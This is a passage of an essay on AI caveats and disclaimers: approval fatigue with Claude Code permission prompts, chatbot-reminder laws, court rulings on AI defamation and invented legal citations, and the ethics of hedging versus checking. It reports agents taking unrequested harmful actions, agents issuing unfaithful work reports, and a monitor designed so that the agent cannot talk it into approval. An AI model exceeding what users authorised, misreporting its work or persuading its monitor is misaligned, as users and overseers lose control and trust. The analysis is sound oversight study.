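Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Rules are easier to audit, since an auditor can check a log to see whether an agent asked about the changed bank details. A model with good judgment might do better in cases no rule covers, but an outsider would find it harder to tell whether it left out a caveat by mistake or for good reason. Both documents describe intended rather than actual behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

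### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the most detailed public figures on how people respond to repeated prompts from an AI agent. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a figure of 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

At face value, the share of requests that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, but Claude may also have proposed fewer bad commands as Anthropic released better models, and Anthropic may have calculated the two figures differently.

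Three very different users could have the same approval rate. One is habituated and clicks without reading. Another has good reason to trust the agent, because its commands have nearly always been fine and the ones on the screen look familiar. A third is practicing rational neglect and thinks that reading hundreds of good commands would be worse than letting an occasional bad one through.

The approval rate can't distinguish users who catch dangerous commands from users who miss them, because dangerous commands are rare. Suppose an agent requests approval for 1,000 commands, five of which are dangerous, and the user refuses 25 harmless ones, perhaps because they would prefer a different method. The approval rate is 97.0% if the user also refuses all five dangerous commands and 97.5% if they approve all five. A company that tracked only this rate could fail to notice that users had stopped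 paying attention.

A more informative figure from Anthropic is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it begins a task, so they clearly read some of what the agent shows them. Habituation can explain why users reject plans more often than commands, since plans presumably appear less often and vary more. But the other two explanations also predict this difference, because plans may have more problems and a minute spent correcting one can save an hour of work. Some rejections may only be requests for a revision.

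Whatever the cause, a plan seems a good place for a caveat. If the billing agent had proposed testing its script only on customers with complete records, the developer would have learned of the gap while still thinking about how to do the job. A caveat in the last line of a finished report reaches the developer when they most want to move on.

Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about Bash commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Habituation alone doesn't explain this well, because someone who no longer notices a prompt has no reason to turn it off. These users noticed the prompts and decided they weren't worth the interruption. Some may have realized that they had stopped reading the prompts, in which case habituation led to the decision.

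### How approval changes with experience

In early 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much independence people give its agents. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40%, according to notes on the website jc-aiwiki. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some people may simply be changing the default settings to suit themselves as they get to know the product (study text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

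The comparison may exaggerate how much individuals change. People who distrust the agent or have a bad experience with it are less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group has a larger share of people who were comfortable with it from the start. Following the same people over time would avoid this problem.

The rate at which users interrupted Claude also rose with experience, from about 5% among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among the most experienced. This suggests that experienced users still supervised the agent, but by stepping in when something looked wrong rather than by approving each step. Part of the rise probably comes from how objections are counted, however. A user who has turned off the approval prompts can no longer refuse a command in advance, so an objection that would have counted as a refusal now counts as an interruption.

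People can also step in only when they can see the error. A developer watching the billing agent might stop it from deleting a database, but a script that silently skips some customers would look normal. The jc-aiwiki notes report that the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These are extreme cases, and the typical run still lasted about 45 seconds, but a single caveat at the end of a long run has to cover far more work.

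In Anthropic's test, paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, while the automated check caught them at a steady rate throughout, so the later commands were probably not just harder to recognize. But testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so repetition within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. They may have already been used to such prompts, or have seen no reason to worry about a test environment.

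Manual approval also did worse in real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, Claude did something harmful that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable in severity to deleting rows from a live database. With the automated check, the figure was 2.4%. Users chose their own mode, so the gap could partly reflect different users and tasks, and an AI model graded the harm. Even so, manual approval often failed to stop serious mistakes.

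Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which makes more sense if they aren't also reviewing hundreds of trivial ones. When the automated check blocks a command, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue, and the tool goes back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An approval prompt is then rare and follows actual signs of trouble, so it resembles the question about changed bank details. Anthropic's published figures don't show whether users read it more carefully.

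### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York and California have passed laws requiring certain chatbots to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The laws responded to several deaths by suicide that people had linked to chatbots, and they rest on the idea that users who remember what they are talking to will become less dependent on it. Like caveats, these reminders can lose their effect when repeated. They aren't quite caveats themselves, because they concern what the chatbot is rather than whether its statements are true.

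Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people a chatbot isn't human may not work and could do harm. *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, a UW-Milwaukee news article, summarizes their argument. People in relationships with chatbots generally know that the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway. Many confide in it because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken.

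Reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person could also hurt them. Some users get real comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder raises this when they may already feel alone. In the most extreme case, the researchers warn, a reminder could encourage someone to think of suicide as a way of joining the chatbot. They cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed such a wish.

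The argument that users already know they are talking to a machine is convincing for adults who choose a companion chatbot. General AI notices and the American alcohol label have the same weakness of telling people what they already know. The argument is less convincing for children or people who never meant to talk to a machine, and the researchers accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts. Their warning that reminders could cause harm is more speculative. One message isn't enough to show that a reminder caused or worsened anything, and the paper reports no experiment comparing users who received reminders with users who didn't.

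A reminder can distress people only if they take it in. If users habituate to it and stop noticing it after a few weeks, it will do less good than lawmakers hope and less harm than the researchers fear. The worst effects might then come early, or after a break, when users notice the words again.

Timing may therefore matter more than the number of reminders. A label that stays on the screen is completely predictable, and people in Turatto's experiments learned to ignore predictable flashes most thoroughly. A reminder that appears at fixed times is harder to overlook, but it appears whether the user is planning a holiday or describing a bereavement. Laestadius wants research on when chatbots should send or pause reminders. A system that can recognize a crisis well enough to hold back the reminder could presumably also offer more useful help, such as a crisis line number.

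### Caveats that never reach the reader

Repetition weakens a caveat for readers who see it, but a caveat can also be lost before it reaches the person making a decision. Suppose the developer reads all twenty of the agent's reports and tells a manager that the billing changes are finished, and the manager decides to delete the old database. The manager never saw the words "I have not verified this," so could not have become used to them. New wording or a brighter color in the original report would not have helped the manager.

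If each person or program that passes on a report has an 80% chance of keeping its caveat, the caveat survives three handovers only about half the time. The 80% is illustrative, but a caveat is an obvious thing to cut from a summary. This is especially true when every report has the same one, because a sentence that could apply to any change looks like filler. "Customers without an address are not in the new database" is more likely to survive, because it is a fact about the result and a summary without it would be plainly incomplete.

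Habituation can also be how a caveat first gets lost, since a developer who no longer notices the caveat at the end of an agent's report can't pass it on. An AI model that summarizes the twentieth report in a fresh session hasn't read the other nineteen, so it can't have habituated to the caveat in the same way, but it may have learned in training to treat such lines as unimportant.

Before Claude Code's automated check judges a command, Anthropic's system deletes everything Claude has written in its own words, along with the output of its tools. The checking model receives only the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic did this so that Claude could not persuade the checking model to approve something, for example by asserting that the user had already agreed. In tests, the checking model was worse at catching unauthorized actions when it was also given the deleted material.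 But the deletion also removes caveats such as "I did not test this on customers with an empty address field."

The loss is probably acceptable here, because the checker's job is to stop dangerous actions, and an agent that can win approval by sounding careful is a bigger risk than one whose honest doubts go unread. But the checker's approval is no evidence that anyone considered the caveat. A developer who sees that the billing script passed an automated check could easily assume that someone did.

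Information also goes missing when one agent gives work to another. Inside the second agent's session, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task that no person requested looks authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the handover, while it is still clear who came up with it, and checks again when the second agent returns its results. If the second check finds a problem, the system puts a security warning at the top of the results and passes them on. The first agent then decides what to do with the warning, and the user may never hear of it unless that agent mentions it.

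The limits of a permission can get lost in a similar way. Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, one user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change but had said nothing about overwriting the project's history. The checker made this mistake even with access to the user's exact words. Someone who sees only a summary of what the user approved is even less likely to notice where the approval stopped.

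The most reliable remedy may be to store the caveat outside the prose. A coding tool could attach "not tested on empty addresses" to the change as a field and block deletion of the old database until someone cleared that field. The deletion would then stay blocked even if the developer and the manager left the missing test out of their summaries.

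## How courts and regulators treat a disclaimer

Courts have started to decide whether a disclaimer protects the company behind an AI system, and whether users are responsible for the AI errors they pass on. These rulings show how courts have divided the duty to check AI output between companies and users. They don't settle whether that division is right, because a legal rule can be unfair, and courts decided several of the best-known cases partly on grounds unrelated to warnings.

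### A case the warnings helped to win

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by an American gun rights group against the attorney general of Washington state. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes the exchange. ChatGPT accurately summarized the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it replied that it couldn't read documents on the internet. After he kept trying, it told him that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl discovered this within an hour and a half, and according to the ABA Journal he never published the claim.

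Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial, on three separate grounds. The warnings mattered most to the first, that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's output as a statement of "actual facts". The judge cited OpenAI's repeated notices that ChatGPT can be wrong. She also cited ChatGPT's statements to Riehl during the conversation that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit began (AEI, *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy*, 2025).

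Those two statements specifically warned Riehl that ChatGPT could not have read the document it claimed to summarize, which is a much better warning than most users get. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and he sat on the board of the group that had filed the lawsuit. The judge relied on all of this together, so the ruling doesn't show that a blanket notice would have been enough for a reader who knew less.

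The second ground was that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. The court also treated OpenAI's warnings as evidence of care. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to make false statements was negligent, but the court replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. The third ground was that Walters admitted he had suffered no harm.

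*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, concludes that the case was too weak to reveal much about when AI companies might be liable. It adds that if disclaimers are enough to rule out defamation, lawsuits of this kind have no future. Walters had raised the same problem in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), where he compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" The comparison suits blanket notices, because people often believe gossip despite that opening, and the person whose reputation suffers never agreed to take the risk. It fits Riehl's conversation less well, because he had particular reasons for doubt and didn't believe the story.

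The court also gave weight to Riehl's having received the warnings repeatedly. AEI's article supports this reasoning because the decision encourages companies to keep warning their users. But the experiments with repeated warnings suggest that readers become less likely to take in a warning each time they see it. If courts extended the court's reasoning to ordinary users, a company could strengthen its legal position by repeating a notice even as users stopped reading it.

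Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that as people come to trust AI more, they become more likely to accept its answers without checking, whatever the disclaimer says. A court would then find it harder to hold that a reasonable user did not take the output as fact. Riehl was using a 2023 chatbot that regularly invented things, whereas a user whose assistant has been right for months has learned to expect correct answers.

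### Companies that answered for their AI's statements

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against Air Canada in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claims case over the airline's chatbot. The decision doesn't show that disclaimers are ineffective, though commentators often cite it as proof. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. Its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

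The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and had not done so. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. The tribunal answered that customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's website is more trustworthy than another, so they don't have to check one against the other. It awarded Moffatt about 651 dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

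The Air Canada decision doesn't mention any notice that the chatbot could make mistakes. The closest thing to a disclaimer was a set of contract terms that Air Canada said protected it, and that defense failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy. Blanchard and colleagues, whose review covers experiments on AI warnings, cite the case when they argue that the legal protection from disclosure "appears limited". The case supports that argument only weakly, because the airline had disclosed nothing about errors. The decision does show that having the correct information one click away did not excuse the chatbot's false statement.

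In May 2026, a regional court in Munich prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims its AI overview had made about a publishing house, and set a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation (LG München I, 2026). The overview appeared when people searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested. It began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious practices, and linked it to other companies it had no connection to.

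The court reasoned that a search engine that lists links can't be expected to investigate every page it finds, but that Google could check its own overview. The overview was a new statement in Google's own name, and Google could compare it with the pages it was based on without contacting anyone. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies, and the source listed first didn't mention the publisher at all, so a comparison would have exposed the error. Google still had not made the comparison after the publisher complained to it in February.

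Google replied that users can follow the links and that they know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that both points might be true but still held Google liable, because a speaker is generally responsible for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it. German courts already apply this rule when people read only the headlines on a front page. The court added that an overview would be far less useful if users had to treat it as unreliable and check every link. Some respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues gave the same reason for not checking.

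Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that the court found a disclaimer insufficient, but the judgment states that the AI overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court gave this as one reason why users had no cause to check the overview. A prominent notice would have removed that reason but not the others, so it might have helped Google a little. The ruling was also on an interim injunction, for which the publisher didn't have to prove that Google was at fault, and Google has announced an appeal.

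The Munich publishers couldn't use European data protection law, because it protects only natural persons. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb relied on that law in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a man convicted of murdering two of his children. The law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and noyb argues that a notice about possible mistakes can't make false data accurate. This is harder to answer than a defamation claim, because a disclaimer can change how a reader understands a statement, which is central to defamation, but not whether the statement is true. OpenAI's better reply is that the law requires only "every reasonable step" to correct errors, which leaves room to argue about what a company can do with a language model. The complaint presents only noyb's side and is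 not a finding by the regulator.

### A disclaimer the judge had not seen

*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counts nine defamation claims over AI output filed in American courts by June 2026. Sergii Grybniak filed the two newest. The US financial regulator had accused him of fraud, but a court found only that he had failed to register an offering of securities. He says AI systems from Google and X.AI reported that a court had held him responsible for fraud or deception. Most of what they wrote was close to the truth, so a reader would see none of the contradictions that alerted Riehl. A notice that AI can make mistakes gives that reader no reason to doubt the one false detail.

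The most informative American ruling since Walters is the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, listed 22 statements by Google's AI products in 2025, including false claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that no reasonable person would rely on the output given its warnings, and that the warnings also showed it had not acted with malice.

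In July 2026 the judge refused. She had no evidence of what the disclaimer said, how prominent it was, or whether the people who asked about Starbuck had seen it, and she would not assume the answers. She said Walters was different because that court ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence. Starbuck also says he had told Google about the problem, complaining publicly in 2023 and 2024 and sending letters that reached its legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared.

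This was a procedural ruling. At such an early stage, a Delaware judge has to accept anything in the complaint that could possibly be true. That included a Google AI system's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. The judge did not say whether Google's disclaimers would ultimately protect it. But she treated their effect as a question of fact, and researchers can answer her questions about wording, prominence and audience. If the case goes to trial, either side could test whether people who use Google's products every day still notice the disclaimers.

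### Lawyers who passed on invented cases

Courts have been stricter with professional users. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and his side filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. In June 2023 the federal judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm $5,000. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also faulted Schwartz and LoDuca for standing by the fake decisions after the court questioned whether they were real.

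Schwartz had tried to check one of the decisions by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said yes. This didn't verify the decision, because he checked ChatGPT's claim only against ChatGPT. LoDuca signed the brief without reading the decisions, so he relied on Schwartz much as Schwartz relied on ChatGPT. The English High Court dealt with a similar chain of reliance in June 2025. A solicitor had filed material based on his client's research, done partly with AI, and 18 of its 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The court held that the solicitor should have checked them himself. It also concluded that written guidance to the profession about the risks of AI was not enough by itself.

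Schwartz told the court that he hadn't known ChatGPT could invent cases. After years of notices and news coverage, few lawyers could say that now, but the problem has grown. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or suspected that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2025, it contained more than 500 cases.

That total shows that general warnings don't stop everyone, but not how often people ignore them, because nobody knows how many court filings use AI or how many lawyers found a false citation and removed it in time. More lawyers now use AI, and opponents have learned to look for invented cases, so the total would rise even if each user had become more careful. Many entries involve people without a lawyer, who may not know how to look up a case. The database also doesn't record how many times anyone had seen a notice,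 so it isn't evidence of habituation.

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its contents rest on a reasonable inquiry. A footnote stating that nobody has checked the citations would contradict that certification. The rule does let a lawyer include a factual claim without evidence if the filing specifically identifies it as one that evidence will probably support after further investigation. This exception covers facts that the other side may hold and the lawyer can't yet obtain, but not citations, which anyone can look up in minutes.

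### Warnings in place of safer designs

American product liability law has moved away from the idea that a warning is enough. The American Law Institute publishes summaries of the law, called Restatements, that courts often follow. A comment in the 1965 version allowed a seller who gave a warning to assume that people would read and heed it. The 1998 version rejects this. According to comment *l* to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a danger out of its product must generally do so rather than leave a significant risk in place and warn about it.

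The comment's reasons resemble those in the research on warnings. A warning may not reach users, they may be inattentive, or they may not be motivated to follow it. Where no reasonable safer design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough. By this standard, the billing agent's caveat was no substitute for the easy test that the agent could have run.

The rule doesn't fit AI text neatly. American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product, and product liability usually covers injuries and property damage but leaves purely financial losses to contract law. A company could also argue that no safer design would prevent some errors, since nobody can build a language model that never makes a false statement. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot asked about an obscure historical figure, but much weaker for an agent that could have run a test and wrote a caveat instead.

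Courts have also recognized that extra warnings have drawbacks. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a construction worker severely burned in a propane fire argued that the labels on the gas cylinders should have described the danger in more detail. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that the main drawback of more text is the time and effort it takes to read, and that "each extra item dilutes the punch of every other item."

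Williams was concerned with many warnings crowding one label, not with one warning shown many times, but both make it harder for readers to find the sentence they need. His reasoning is also an argument against having the billing agent list every condition it left untested. But courts don't always show this restraint, and a company that fears being sued for a missing warning has good reason to add one. Similar incentives have spread Proposition 65 signs across California.

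### Who could have checked, and who was told

The cost of checking comes up in nearly all of these decisions. Air Canada knew its own fare rules, Google could compare its overview with the sources, and a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes. American courts have a traditional way to weigh such costs, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is careless if they skip a precaution for which

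B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. It is nearly the same comparison that Herley used to defend people who ignore security advice.

Suppose the billing script has a 1 in 200 chance of dropping some customers, which would cost $50,000. The expected loss is $250. If a test costs the agent $1 and the developer $100 in working time, both should have run it, and a court could divide the blame between the developer and the company responsible for the agent. The caveat changes this only as far as it changes behavior. If one developer in ten still responds to "I have not verified this" by testing the script, and the test always finds the problem, the caveat lowers the expected loss to $225, which is still far more than the $1 the agent would have spent. On this reasoning, habituation weakens a disclaimer in law as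 well as in practice, although none of these courts measured habituation.

Courts also consider whether the reader had reason to rely on the output. The court in Walters stressed that Riehl had every reason to doubt what he read, while the Canadian tribunal found it reasonable for a grieving customer to believe an airline about its own fares. The Munich court reasoned that a company offering answers so that people don't have to read the sources should expect that they won't. Companies sell coding agents on a similar promise, so they can foresee that developers will approve an agent's report without repeating the work.

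The decisions are less consistent about how specific a warning must be, because few of the companies gave a specific one. The clearest example of a specific warning is ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link, which appeared in the one case where warnings clearly helped. Such a warning can lose much of its force if the system's later answers contradict it, as when ChatGPT told Riehl that it couldn't read the complaint and later described its contents.

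Several of the cases also depend on whether the injured person warned the company. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, so he could not have received punitive damages even if he had won. The Munich publisher and Starbuck both say that they complained and that the false statements continued. The Munich court considered a rule requiring Google to check an overview only after a complaint, and found that Google would have broken even that rule. Once a company knows about a particular error, a general notice that errors are possible is a poor reason not to correct it. The same would apply to the billing agent if a failed test had already shown it that some customers had no address.

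## Whether flagging a claim as unchecked replaces checking it

Courts sometimes excuse conduct that was still wrong, so the rulings don't settle whether the billing agent should have run a test. A company has duties even if, as some people suspect, a program can't have any. The company must decide whether to build an agent that tests its work or one that only says it hasn't.

### The case for discharge by disclosure

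Someone who states a claim without qualification invites others to rely on it. If the speaker hasn't checked the claim, doing this is wrong because listeners take a risk they don't know about. A speaker who flags the claim as unchecked no longer invites that reliance. Listeners can then check for themselves, wait, or knowingly take the risk. Nobody has misled them, so the speaker has done nothing wrong.

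In the philosophy of language, Benton and van Elswyk's *Hedged Assertion* (2020) argues that someone who says "Jane left the party" presents themselves as knowing it, while someone who adds "I think" claims less and takes on less responsibility. If the second speaker does think so, they do nothing wrong, even if Jane is still there. Van Elswyk's later paper, *Hedged testimony*, points out that without hedges, people who didn't know something would have to choose between silence and deception. An AI agent that suspects a bug but can't confirm it should be able to mention it.

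The argument is also attractive because developers know their own needs. Someone building a throwaway prototype may not think tests are worthwhile, and a flag lets them decide.

However, the billing agent's report flatly states that the script copied all the customer records, and then adds "I have not verified this." Benton and van Elswyk note that "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds contradictory. The agent's report is less contradictory, since people can know things they haven't personally verified, but it still gives the developer an assurance and then partly retracts it. A proper hedge would be "The script should copy every record, but I haven't compared the totals."

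A hedge can also be too weak to cancel an assurance. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that repaired a plugin and tested it only against a stand-in for the real program. The agent told the user that the program "should start normally" and asked them to retry, but the program hung. The researchers counted the report as unfaithful despite the "should", because the agent had also assured the user of something its test didn't support.

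### Honesty and care

Discharge by disclosure assumes that an unchecked claim can wrong people only by misleading them. Benton and van Elswyk give a reason to doubt this while criticizing a rival theory of assertion. Someone who announces that they are breaking a rule is being cooperative, but they are still breaking it. So if the agent had a duty to test the script, its last line was an admission that it had breached that duty.

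Whether the AI had a duty to check depends partly on what the developer could expect of it. Goldberg argues in *Should have known* that a person should have known something if others legitimately expected them to, even if their evidence didn't reveal it. Such expectations often come from a person's role. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* discusses his example of Jackie, who believes that she and Jill need only apples from the market. They also need milk, and Jill rightly expected her to know that. If Jackie had said on her way out, "I haven't checked what we need," she would have been honest, but it would still have been her job to find out.

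The developer gave the agent the job of moving the customer records and could reasonably expect it to check whether they had all moved. Goldberg also separates "should have known" from blame, so we can say that the agent should have known about the missing records without deciding whether anyone can blame a program.

Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, objects that basing duties on expectations lets bad social norms affect what people ought to know. If every coding agent skipped its tests and admitted it, developers would become habituated and stop expecting tests, and the duty to run them might seem to disappear. Goldberg can reply that only legitimate expectations count, but then something else has to make them legitimate. The harm itself is a firmer basis for the duty, since customers lose their records whether or not anyone expected a test.

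Philosophers also disagree about whether people have a purely intellectual duty to gather evidence. Hall and Johnson argued in 1998 that they do, because people have a more basic duty to believe truths. Flores and Woodard, in *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, defend norms of this kind but find that argument implausibly strong. Other philosophers think reasons to gather evidence are only practical or moral. The billing case doesn't depend on who is right, because a moral duty to protect other people's records would be enough to require checking.

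The agent has a duty to be honest and a duty of care, and the two are easy to confuse. Honesty requires its words to match what it did and what it knows, so a true flag in plain view can be enough even if nobody reads it. Whether the agent has taken care depends on what will happen to people as a result, and therefore on what the reader will foreseeably do. If the developer will probably skip the flag, writing it does little to protect anyone.

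Habituation therefore matters much more for judging a company's care than its honesty. A company that has read the research on repeated warnings can foresee that a caveat worded identically at the end of every answer will lose much of its effect. Readers don't have to respond to such a caveat, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even though they had to answer every prompt.

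Defenders of disclosure can object that adults are responsible for their own attention. The developer could have read the twentieth report properly, and should have compared the databases before the company deleted one. Van Elswyk's account supports part of this objection. Someone who passes on a claim can refer challenges back to the original speaker only as far as that speaker vouched for it. If the developer told a manager flatly that every customer was in the new database, they vouched for more than the agent had.

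But the developer's fault doesn't excuse the agent, because both can neglect the same danger. The objection is also weaker here because the agent helped cause the developer's inattention by ending nineteen reports with the same sentence. And it doesn't apply to the customers. The developer may be able to accept a risk on their own behalf, but the customers never saw the flag or agreed to the risk.

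### What a needless flag costs later

Needless flags have to be judged as a policy, because an agent's developer trains or instructs it to follow a policy that produces the same sentence thousands of times. A single needless flag seems harmless, since it is true, takes a second to read, and might occasionally help. But the policy has to be judged by all its effects, including how each flag changes the way people read later ones.

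The three-week phone experiment gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a developer acts on 87% of important flags at first, and each needless flag cuts the odds of a response by 2.7%, as each unchanging warning did for the students. One needless flag lowers the 87% by only about 0.3 percentage points, but nineteen lower it to 80%. If the twentieth flag concerns a $50,000 loss, the nineteen before it have raised the expected loss by about $3,500. If a test costs $1, the agent could have spent $19 testing those nineteen claims instead of flagging them.

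The students were judging phone apps, so the real cost could be much higher or lower than $3,500. But the nineteen flags would be cheaper than the tests only if that estimate were nearly 200 times too high.

Van Elswyk argues that hedges exist to alert listeners to the risk of believing a claim. They must do this reliably, he says, because otherwise listeners would stop adjusting their beliefs in response and speakers would have little reason to hedge. He proposes that speakers must really be in the position that their hedge signals. The billing agent followed this rule in all twenty reports, since it hadn't verified anything. So requiring hedges to be honest can't by itself prevent speakers from using them so often that listeners stop responding.

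He also describes strategic hedging, in which people claim to know less than they do to be polite or avoid blame. His rule permits this and listeners can rarely detect it, but it deprives them of information the speaker could have given. An agent that writes "not verified" when it could have checked the claim in seconds causes a similar loss, even though it misrepresents nothing.

One company's needless flags may also make users less attentive to another company's, because habituation carries over between messages that look alike. Each company gets whatever legal protection its own flags provide, but users' reduced attention affects all of them.

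### When the agent can check more cheaply

The best practical objection to a duty to check is probably that checking everything would be wasteful. Flores and Woodard answer a similar worry about intellectual duties by noting that other demands can override a duty, and that some duties leave people free to choose how to fulfill them. A duty to take reasonable steps is flexible in the same way. How much checking is reasonable depends on the effort it takes, which may be very different for an agent and a reader.

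In the earlier example of 1,000 statements with 50 errors, it wasn't worth the reader's time to check everything at 2 minutes each. Now suppose the agent can check a statement for the equivalent of 0.1 minutes of the reader's time, catches the same 80% of errors, and corrects those it finds at no extra cost. An error that gets through still costs the reader 30 minutes, so a check pays if the chance of an error is above

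0.1 / (0.8 × 30) = 0.42%.

Even statements the agent has no particular reason to doubt are wrong more often than that. Checking all 1,000 statements takes 100 minutes and catches 40 errors that would have taken up 1,200 minutes of the reader's time. This saves a net 1,100 minutes and leaves 10 errors. When the agent only flagged statements and the reader checked the 130 flagged ones, the saving was 580 minutes and 22 errors remained.

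The best policy changes as the agent's checks become more expensive. The table shows the net minutes saved.

| Cost of one check by the agent, in minutes | Agent checks all 1,000 | Agent checks only the 130 it would have flagged | Reader checks the 130 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 827 | 580 |
| 0.5 | 700 | 775 | 580 |
| 1 | 200 | 710 | 580 |
| 2 | −800 | 580 | 580 |
| 5 | −3,800 | 190 | 580 |

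If a check takes more than about 0.4 minutes, the agent should check only the statements it doubts. If it takes more than 2 minutes, the reader can check faster, so flagging is better. The objection about waste therefore holds only for slow checks.

The figures in the last column hold only if the reader acts on every flag. A more habituated reader acts on fewer of them, so the agent should do more of the checking itself. If the reader acts on one flag in five, for example, the time saved falls from 580 minutes to 116, and the agent should check its doubtful statements even if each check takes 5 minutes.

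Yang and colleagues offer some evidence about the assumed time lost to an error. They traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim in a coding agent's report and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Dealing with the problem took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time and a median of 5.6. These figures leave out the time users spent reading and thinking between messages, and the cases don't include errors that nobody noticed. Even if an error took only 5.6 minutes to deal with, checking every statement at 0.1 minutes each would save more time than it took.

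A catch rate of 80% also seems realistic for some kinds of error. The same researchers built a detector with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares a report with the record of the agent's work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the model was simply given the same material and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. Such a detector could miss an error that left no trace in the record, though, so it can't replace running the script.

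The agent can't check some claims. It may have no access to a live database, or the answer may depend on what a customer meant in an email. Suppose it can't check 200 of the 1,000 statements, and these are wrong as often as the other 800 were before checking. Checking the 800 leaves 8 errors among them, but the 200 still contain 10.

If the agent flags all 200 statements it can't check, a reader who spends 2 minutes on each will lose time overall, because only 5% of them are wrong. A better policy is to flag only those the agent also has some reason to doubt. If the flag is as accurate as before, the agent will flag 26 statements, of which 7 are wrong, and checking them saves the reader 116 minutes. The reader also sees 26 flags instead of 130, which should slow habituation.

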